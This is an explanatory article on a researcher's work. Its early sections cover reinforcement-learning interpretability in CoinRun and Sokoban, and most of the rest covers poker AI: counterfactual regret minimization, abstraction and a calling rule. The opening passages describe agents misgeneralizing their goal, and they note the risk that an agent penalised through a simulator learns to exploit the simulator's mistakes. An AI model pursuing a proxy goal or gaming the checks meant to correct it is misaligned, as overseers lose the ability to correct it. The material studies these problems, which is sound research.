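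Another limit, more important for safety, is that the simulated agent always took its most likely action, whereas a real agent often chooses at random according to its policy's probabilities. If the policy gives a dangerous action a 5% chance and a safe one 95%, the simulated agent would never take the dangerous action, but the real agent would take it about once in every 20 such choices. The team also analysed only one layer of the agent, the hidden state, and the method requires that gradients can pass through the whole agent.

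They proposed using the simulator to make training safer. They would search for simulated runs in which the agent assigns high value to situations that people consider bad, then freeze the simulator, unfreeze the agent and penalise that behaviour. The agent would never have to act harmfully in the real world. They didn't try this. An obvious risk is that the agent would learn to exploit mistakes in the simulator, or would stop misbehaving only in situations the simulator can reproduce.

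### Goal misgeneralization

The proposal also assumes that an agent's value output reveals what it will pursue. The other CoinRun project at the same camp gives a reason to doubt this. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) studied the agents that run past a misplaced coin to the end of the level. Sharkey thought of the CoinRun demonstration, and Chiswick helped adapt the code that trained the agents, according to the paper. This is the most specific record of his technical work at the 2021 camp.

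Langosco and colleagues call the coin agents' failure *goal misgeneralization*. To distinguish it from incompetence, they compare two probabilities for a run of play τ. The first, p_agt(τ), is the probability that an agent pursuing a goal would produce τ, averaged over possible goals. The second, p_dev(τ), is the corresponding average over policies with no goal. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if it earns little reward in the new setting and p_agt is, on average, higher than p_dev. In a small grid world, the formula gave a 99.99% probability of goal-directed behaviour to a policy that reliably went to the goal's old position, and about 7% to one that got stuck. The computation is impractical for anything as complex as CoinRun, so the researchers inferred the agents' goals from their behaviour.

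The agents in these experiments had two outputs, an *actor* that picks actions and a *critic* that estimates value. The critic gave high values near the wall at the end of a level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent went straight through and kept going right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. An actor with the critic's goal would have stopped there. A search for situations with high value would therefore have found walls, even though the agent kept moving right past them.

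More varied training helps. Agents went for the coin much more reliably when even 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that placing the coin anywhere in the last fifth of each training level was enough for an agent to find it anywhere in a new level. Both remedies require the designer to know which two things occur together in the training levels. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent called ACE acquired the right goal after it continued learning on levels with misplaced coins, where it received no reward information.

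### Agents' plans and goals in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have since produced the kind of evidence that the draft lacks, mostly in simpler games. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a recurrent agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The agent had no built-in model of the game or planning procedure. The researchers trained simple classifiers, called *probes*, to predict from the agent's internal activity where it would later push each box. The predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets, and these routes changed as the agent found obstacles. Editing the internal plans changed what the agent did. The researchers call their results the first mechanistic evidence that such an agent can learn to plan.

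In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found that a Sokoban agent's plans can be read even without probes. The agent's hidden state has 96 *channels*, each a grid with one neuron for every square of the board. In some channels, high activity on a square means that a box there will later move in a particular direction. The researchers could label all but 21 of the channels. Erasing the stored memory of the 59 channels that hold plans cut the rate of solved puzzles by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. Erasing a random 37 of the plan channels still cut it by 41.3%, so the larger number of plan channels doesn't fully explain the difference.

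These results are consistent with the difficulty with single neurons in CoinRun, because a Sokoban channel is already a group of neurons that do the same job on different squares, and the network's layout matches the board. Channels don't always have such distinct roles. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* reports that a maze-solving agent reuses the same channels for different targets, although adding a constant to one channel's activity can completely redirect the agent.

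Goals remain harder to read than plans, and one recent approach predicts them from the agent's training without looking inside the network. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* trained agents to find coloured shapes in mazes, some with one goal and others with two in succession. Each agent's choices between pairs of objects were then fairly consistent. Scores fitted to some of the pairs correctly predicted, for about 90% of the remaining pairs, which object the agent would choose more often. Another model simulates training with a few hidden variables that change according to what earns reward. It predicted these preferences well, even for kinds of training it had not been fitted to.

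Shape usually influenced the agents more than colour did. Langosco and colleagues had seen the opposite in their maze experiment, where an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. When two successive training goals shared a colour or shape, reversing their order could substantially change the agent's preferences.

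## Poker AI: how Chiswick explained it and what he thought it was for

Chiswick wrote far more in his own name about poker than about safety. He wrote his *AI Poker Tutorial* for poker players who want to understand how poker programs work and for programmers who want to write one. He never finished it, and several later chapters are only headings. The worked examples are a good introduction to the subject, though some contain small errors.

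### Why hidden cards are a problem

A program can play a game like chess by listing the possible moves and the replies to each, then working backwards from the end. In Chiswick's example, the first player goes left or right and the second player then picks one of two outcomes. Going left leads to 5 points or 1 point for the first player, and going right leads to −3 or 6. Whatever one player wins the other loses, so the second player would answer left with 1 and right with −3. The first player should therefore go left. According to *heads up limit poker is solved* (2017), the standard algorithms of this kind date from the 1950s, but the first efficient technique for games with hidden information came only in 1992.

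Kuhn poker, a game with three cards and one bet, is enough to show the difficulty. Each player puts one chip in the pot, keeps one chip for betting and gets one card from a deck of queen, king and ace. The first player bets or checks (passes). If the first player checks, the second can check or bet. A player facing a bet must call it or fold. The higher card wins unless someone folds. The winner gains one chip, or two if a bet was called.

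Suppose the second player has the king and faces a bet. Calling wins two chips if the first player has the queen and loses two if it's the ace, while folding loses one either way. A look-ahead search would call against the queen and fold against the ace, but the player can't see which card it is. Both cases belong to the same *information set*, a group of situations that look identical to the player who must act, because that player's card and the betting so far are the same. How good a call is depends on how often the first player bluffs, and how often the first player should bluff depends on how often the second calls, so neither can be worked out before the other.

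Poker researchers get out of this circle by looking for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy limits how much any opponent can win on average. Solving a poker game means finding such a strategy.

### Solving Kuhn poker by hand

Some choices in Kuhn poker are easy. A player should never call with the queen and should always call with the ace. The first player has no reason to bet the king, because an opponent with the queen will fold and one with the ace will call. For the other choices, Chiswick uses the fact that a player who mixes two actions in equilibrium must earn the same from both, since otherwise the player would do better by dropping the worse one.

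Let x be the probability that the first player bets the queen, and y the probability that they bet the ace. A second player who calls with the king risks one chip to win the three in the pot. The call breaks even when 3x = y, so the first player should bluff with the queen a third as often as they bet the ace.

Now let a be the probability that the second player calls with the king. A bluff with the queen risks one chip to win two, and it always fails against the ace. It breaks even when

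½(−1) + ½[−a + 2(1 − a)] = 0,

which gives a = 1/3. Similar calculations show that the second player should bluff with the queen a third of the time after a check, and that a first player who has checked the king should call a bet with probability (1 + y)/3.

The tutorial has question marks where the value of y should be and stops before calculating the value of the game. Adding up the payoffs from the six possible deals gives both.

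| First player's card | Second player's card | First player's average profit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ace | King | 1 + y/3 |
| Ace | Queen | 4/3 − y/3 |
| King | Ace | −4/3 − y/3 |
| King | Queen | 2/3 + y/3 |
| Queen | Ace | −1 − y/3 |
| Queen | King | −1 + y/3 |

The terms in y cancel, and the profits sum to −1/3. Each deal is equally likely, so the first player loses 1/18 of a chip per hand on average. Any y from 0 to 1 gives the same result, provided the other probabilities follow from y, which is why Chiswick's equations did not give a single value for y.

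### Regret

Each player in Kuhn poker has six information sets with two actions in each, which makes 2⁶ = 64 complete plans and 64 × 64 = 4,096 pairs of plans. The tutorial gives the much larger 2⁶⁴. Linear programming, a standard method, can solve a table of these pairs, and Chiswick shows how the structure of the game tree shrinks it to 12 by 12. Even the smaller kind of table is impractical for poker as people play it, so researchers mostly have programs learn by playing against themselves.

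The learning uses *regret*, which is what another action would have earned minus what the player earned. If both players in rock-paper-scissors throw scissors, rock would have won a point and paper would have lost one, so the regrets for rock, paper and scissors are [1, −1, 0]. The tutorial lists [1, 0, −1] instead, and the error carries over into every later total in its table.

*Regret matching* chooses each action in proportion to its accumulated regret. If R(a) is the total for action a, and R⁺(a) is the same number with negative values replaced by zero, then

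probability of a = R⁺(a) / sum of R⁺ over all actions.

Regret totals of 5, 10 and 5 give probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. If no regret is positive, every action gets the same probability. Playing in proportion to regret is less simple than always choosing the action with the highest regret, but it keeps the other actions in use. Chiswick points out that an opponent might happen to throw a lot of scissors early on and much less in the long run.

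### Counterfactual regret minimization

Counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), which researchers at the University of Alberta introduced in 2007, applies regret matching to each information set separately.

1. Set all regrets to zero, so that both players start by acting at random.
2. Use regret matching to get the current strategy at every information set.
3. Go through the game and work out what each action would earn against the opponent's current strategy. The regret is the difference between that and what the current mixture earns.
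4. Weight each regret by the probability that the cards and the opponent's actions would lead to that point, leaving out the player's own earlier actions. This is the "counterfactual" part: it treats the player as having tried to get there.
5. Add the regrets to the totals, add the current strategy to a running average, and return to step 2.

In the first round, for example, both players act at random, so a first player holding a queen loses 0.5 chips on average by betting and 1.25 by checking. Choosing between them at random loses 0.875, so betting has a regret of 0.375 and checking has −0.375. In the second round, the first player therefore always bets the queen. But the second player has learned to call every bet with a king or ace, so the bluff now loses two chips, while checking and folding would lose one. This raises the regret for checking by 1, to 0.625, while the regret for betting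 stays at 0.375. Although the program has no rule about bluffing, the probability of a bluff has gone from 50% to 100% to 37.5% (0.375 out of 1).

CFR keeps an average strategy because of these swings. The tutorial states that the average strategy approaches equilibrium, but the section that would prove it is empty. It can be proved as follows. Let V be the first player's average profit over all rounds so far, and suppose that neither player's average regret is more than a small number ε. Then no fixed strategy would have earned the first player more than V + ε against the opponent's past play. A fixed strategy earns the same on average against those past strategies as it does against their average, so no strategy earns more than V + ε against the second player's average strategy. By the same reasoning, the first player's average strategy earns at least V − ε against any opponent. If both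 play their average strategies, neither can gain more than 2ε by switching, and regret matching drives ε towards zero.

Nothing similar holds for the latest strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, it can keep moving from rock to paper to scissors and lose badly to an opponent who is one step ahead, while the average gets close to a third of each. (In poker the average also has to give more weight to rounds in which the player's own strategy was more likely to reach the information set.)

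The proof applies only to two-player games in which one player's gains equal the other's losses. *Using counterfactual regret minimization to create a competitive multiplayer poker agent* explains that CFR loses its guarantees with more players, and that even a true equilibrium strategy then has no guaranteed level of performance against two arbitrary opponents. The thesis argues that CFR may still play well in practice.

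### Shrinking the game

Texas hold'em is too large for plain CFR, so for about a decade researchers worked on *abstraction*, which replaces the game with a smaller one that resembles it. In his 2017 master's thesis, Chiswick analysed card abstraction in Kuhn poker and betting abstraction in no-limit Royal hold'em, a version of Texas hold'em played with only the 20 cards from ten to ace.

Card abstraction makes a program play different hands in the same way. In Kuhn poker with 100 cards, each player has 200 information sets. Sorting the cards into ten groups of ten reduces that to 20, but then the program must treat card 91 like card 100. Betting abstraction limits bets to certain sizes, such as half the pot and the whole pot, so the program needs a rule for responding when an opponent bets 70% of the pot. Small games are useful for studying the losses from abstraction because one can also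 solve the full game and compare the results.

Waugh (2009) showed in *Abstraction in Large Extensive Games* that a larger, more accurate abstraction can produce a weaker strategy. CFR finds an equilibrium of the smaller game, where the opponent is restricted too, and a strategy that is safe there may have weaknesses that an unrestricted opponent can exploit.

In 2015 the Alberta group essentially solved two-player limit hold'em, in which the rules fix the size of each bet. The same year, professionals beat Carnegie Mellon's program Claudico at the much larger no-limit game. Its successor Libratus won decisively in 2017, and in 2019 the program Pluribus beat professionals at six-player tables. Chiswick told McKenzie that most people had expected this to take much longer. When Chiswick was playing, bets of 50% to 75% of the pot were extremely common, but Libratus often bet more than the pot,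 and strong players copied it. They now study with *solvers*, programs that compute near-equilibrium play for a given situation.

### A rule for human players

The strategies behind these programs fill enormous files that no one can read, a problem similar to one Chiswick later met in CoinRun. In *Most Important Fundamental Rule of Poker Strategy*, Ganzfried and Chiswick (2019) tried to extract a rule for how often to call a bet that a person could remember.

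Many strong players use the *minimum defense frequency* (MDF). If the pot is P and the bet is b, then

MDF = P / (P + b).

Calling this often makes a hopeless bluff break even. For a bet the size of the pot, the MDF is 1/2. But a player whose hands are mostly worse than the bettor's should fold more. Ganzfried and Chiswick therefore added *range advantage* (RA), the probability that the bettor has the better hand plus half the probability of a tie. Their rule is to call with this fraction of hands:

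min(MDF, MDF − 0.5 × RA + 0.25).

With a pot-sized bet and a range advantage of 0.8, the rule gives 0.5 − 0.4 + 0.25 = 0.35, so the player calls 35% of the time instead of 50%.

They found it by solving random small games. Each player gets a card from 1 to 10, the card probabilities differ from game to game, and nobody can raise. They solved 100,000 such games for each of three bet sizes (half, three quarters and all of the pot), then compared simple formulas with the calling frequencies in the solutions.

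| Formula | Mean squared error | Typical error, in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MDF alone | 0.0086 | 9.3 |
| The new rule | 0.0032 | 5.7 |
| The new rule, but 1 − RA when RA is above 0.75 | 0.0024 | 4.9 |
| Quadratic formula | 0.0015 | 3.8 |

The new rule's squared error is 63% lower than that of MDF alone. The last column, the square root of the error, gives a better idea of the gain. The typical miss falls from about nine points to six. Ganzfried and Chiswick measured how well the rule predicts calling frequencies, not how much money it wins. They also describe an extreme case in which the rule fails. If the bettor always has a 10 and the caller always has a 1, the caller should never call, but the rule gives 25% for a pot-sized bet. The version in the third row corrects this, but they didn't choose it because they considered it two rules and wanted one.

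At a real table, players have to estimate the range advantage, and the hands still in play after several rounds of betting are not a random selection. The title is therefore much too strong, but the result, that players should call less when the other player's hands are probably better, is a sensible and easily applied correction to a popular rule of thumb.

### Exploiting weak opponents

By 2024 Chiswick was more interested in opponents who play badly. He told McKenzie that most poker research from about 2007 to 2019 had tried to get as close as possible to equilibrium, and that designing agents to exploit imperfect opponents was also an intriguing challenge. He thought opponent modelling was underdeveloped, and that most work covered only simple cases, such as an opponent who never changes strategy.

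Chiswick's favourite illustration was rock-paper-scissors. The equilibrium is to throw each a third of the time, which breaks even against everyone, including a player who throws rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each. Always throwing paper would win 0.25 points per game from that player, but an opponent who noticed could switch to scissors and win every game. Playing the equilibrium three quarters of the time and paper otherwise cuts both the gain and the maximum loss to a quarter, or about 0.06 and 0.25 points per game. To do better, a program has to recognise the opponent's pattern and notice when it changes. In poker, unlike in rock-paper-scissors, equilibrium play does make money from some mistakes, but it isn't tailored to an opponent's particular weaknesses.

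Others have kept working on both goals. The *‘poker AI’ directory* lists ReBeL (2020), which combined deep reinforcement learning with search, and Player of Games (2021). *Playing the Player* (2025) is closer to what Chiswick wanted. It describes a program called Patrick that starts from sound, hard-to-exploit play, records everything it has observed opponents do, and uses more specialised modules to take advantage of those opponents.

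When McKenzie asked about large language models in late 2024, Chiswick said he had seen little crossover with poker so far. Poker is an awkward test for a model that gives one answer at a time, because the right strategy is often a mixture of actions. In Kuhn poker, a second player who always folds the king to a bet picks the more common equilibrium action every time, and would score well on a test that counted how often players chose that action. But an opponent who noticed could bluff with every queen and lose an average of 0.5 chips with that card instead of 1. *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies* (2026) studies mixed strategies in no-limit hold'em, using six-player games and decisions in which two players remain after the first shared cards appear.

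### Poker as a way to teach reasoning

Chiswick's main argument for poker was that it can help people reason better. Players get used to weighing outcomes by their probabilities, paying attention to small details and acting on a good decision even when angry about the last hand. He admitted that the habit has drawbacks, such as doing a full analysis before buying a plane ticket, and he thought years of online play could dull a person's emotions.

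Ross Rheingans-Yoo, who had helped train interns at Jane Street, argued in 2024 that poker teaches this badly. Players usually fold without showing their cards, so by his estimate an hour of live play reveals only two or three hands, and learners rarely find out whether they were right for the right reasons. They also spend most of their time waiting. Citing poker forums, he estimated that becoming good takes 500 to 1,000 hours. He added that weak opponents can teach bad lessons and that bluffing has no natural counterpart in the kind of trading he taught. He preferred Figgie, a card-trading game that Jane Street had invented for its interns, in which each player sees the other three hands after every round.

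A former professional replied that the poor feedback and the boredom were part of the value, because they train emotional control and life is often just as unclear. But the same player said that people rarely use lessons from poker elsewhere and that playing mostly makes them better at poker. This is a serious problem for Chiswick's claim because it comes from someone with thousands of hours of practice.

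Chiswick changed Rheingans-Yoo's mind when they talked at a conference that summer. Rheingans-Yoo added a note to his essay saying he now believed there was a far better way to use poker than any he had considered. He later explained that he had spent too long trying to play closer to equilibrium and should have started trying to understand and exploit his opponents much earlier. He still thought beginners should learn some of the skills separately before combining them in a full game.

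They built a course on this idea. The Commons' *AI Poker Camp (Summer Beta)* advertised two evening classes a week in San Francisco from 15 July to 15 August 2024, for 16 to 24 students who could program in Python but didn't need to know poker. Students wrote programs for a series of games that began with Kuhn poker and ended with Royal hold'em, and each week the programs played one another. Chiswick told McKenzie that going straight into the competition had not been satisfying enough, so the teachers added a series of practice opponents to beat first. They also entered flawed programs of their own in the main competition, so students had to find and exploit weaknesses. Otherwise, the winner would usually have been whoever best implemented the equilibrium algorithm. McKenzie suggested that shared opponents also make students more willing to help each other, and Chiswick agreed that this had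 worked.

In September the two ran rock-paper-scissors hackathons on the same principle, with five rounds of increasingly difficult programs, starting with ones that each threw only one shape. Their pitch for a company, *Competition arena for AI game agents*, quotes enthusiastic participants, one of whom felt they were using a part of their brain they hadn't used since college. The participants' enthusiasm is a good sign for a course, but it doesn't show that anyone reasoned better afterwards, and no known test measured whether they did.

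The company, Overbet.ai, was to host real-money contests between game-playing programs, starting with poker. Chiswick and Rheingans-Yoo's list of further ideas included research on the interpretability of models trained on games, the subject of Chiswick's 2021 project. The pitch, the tutorial and the 2019 paper don't mention AI safety.
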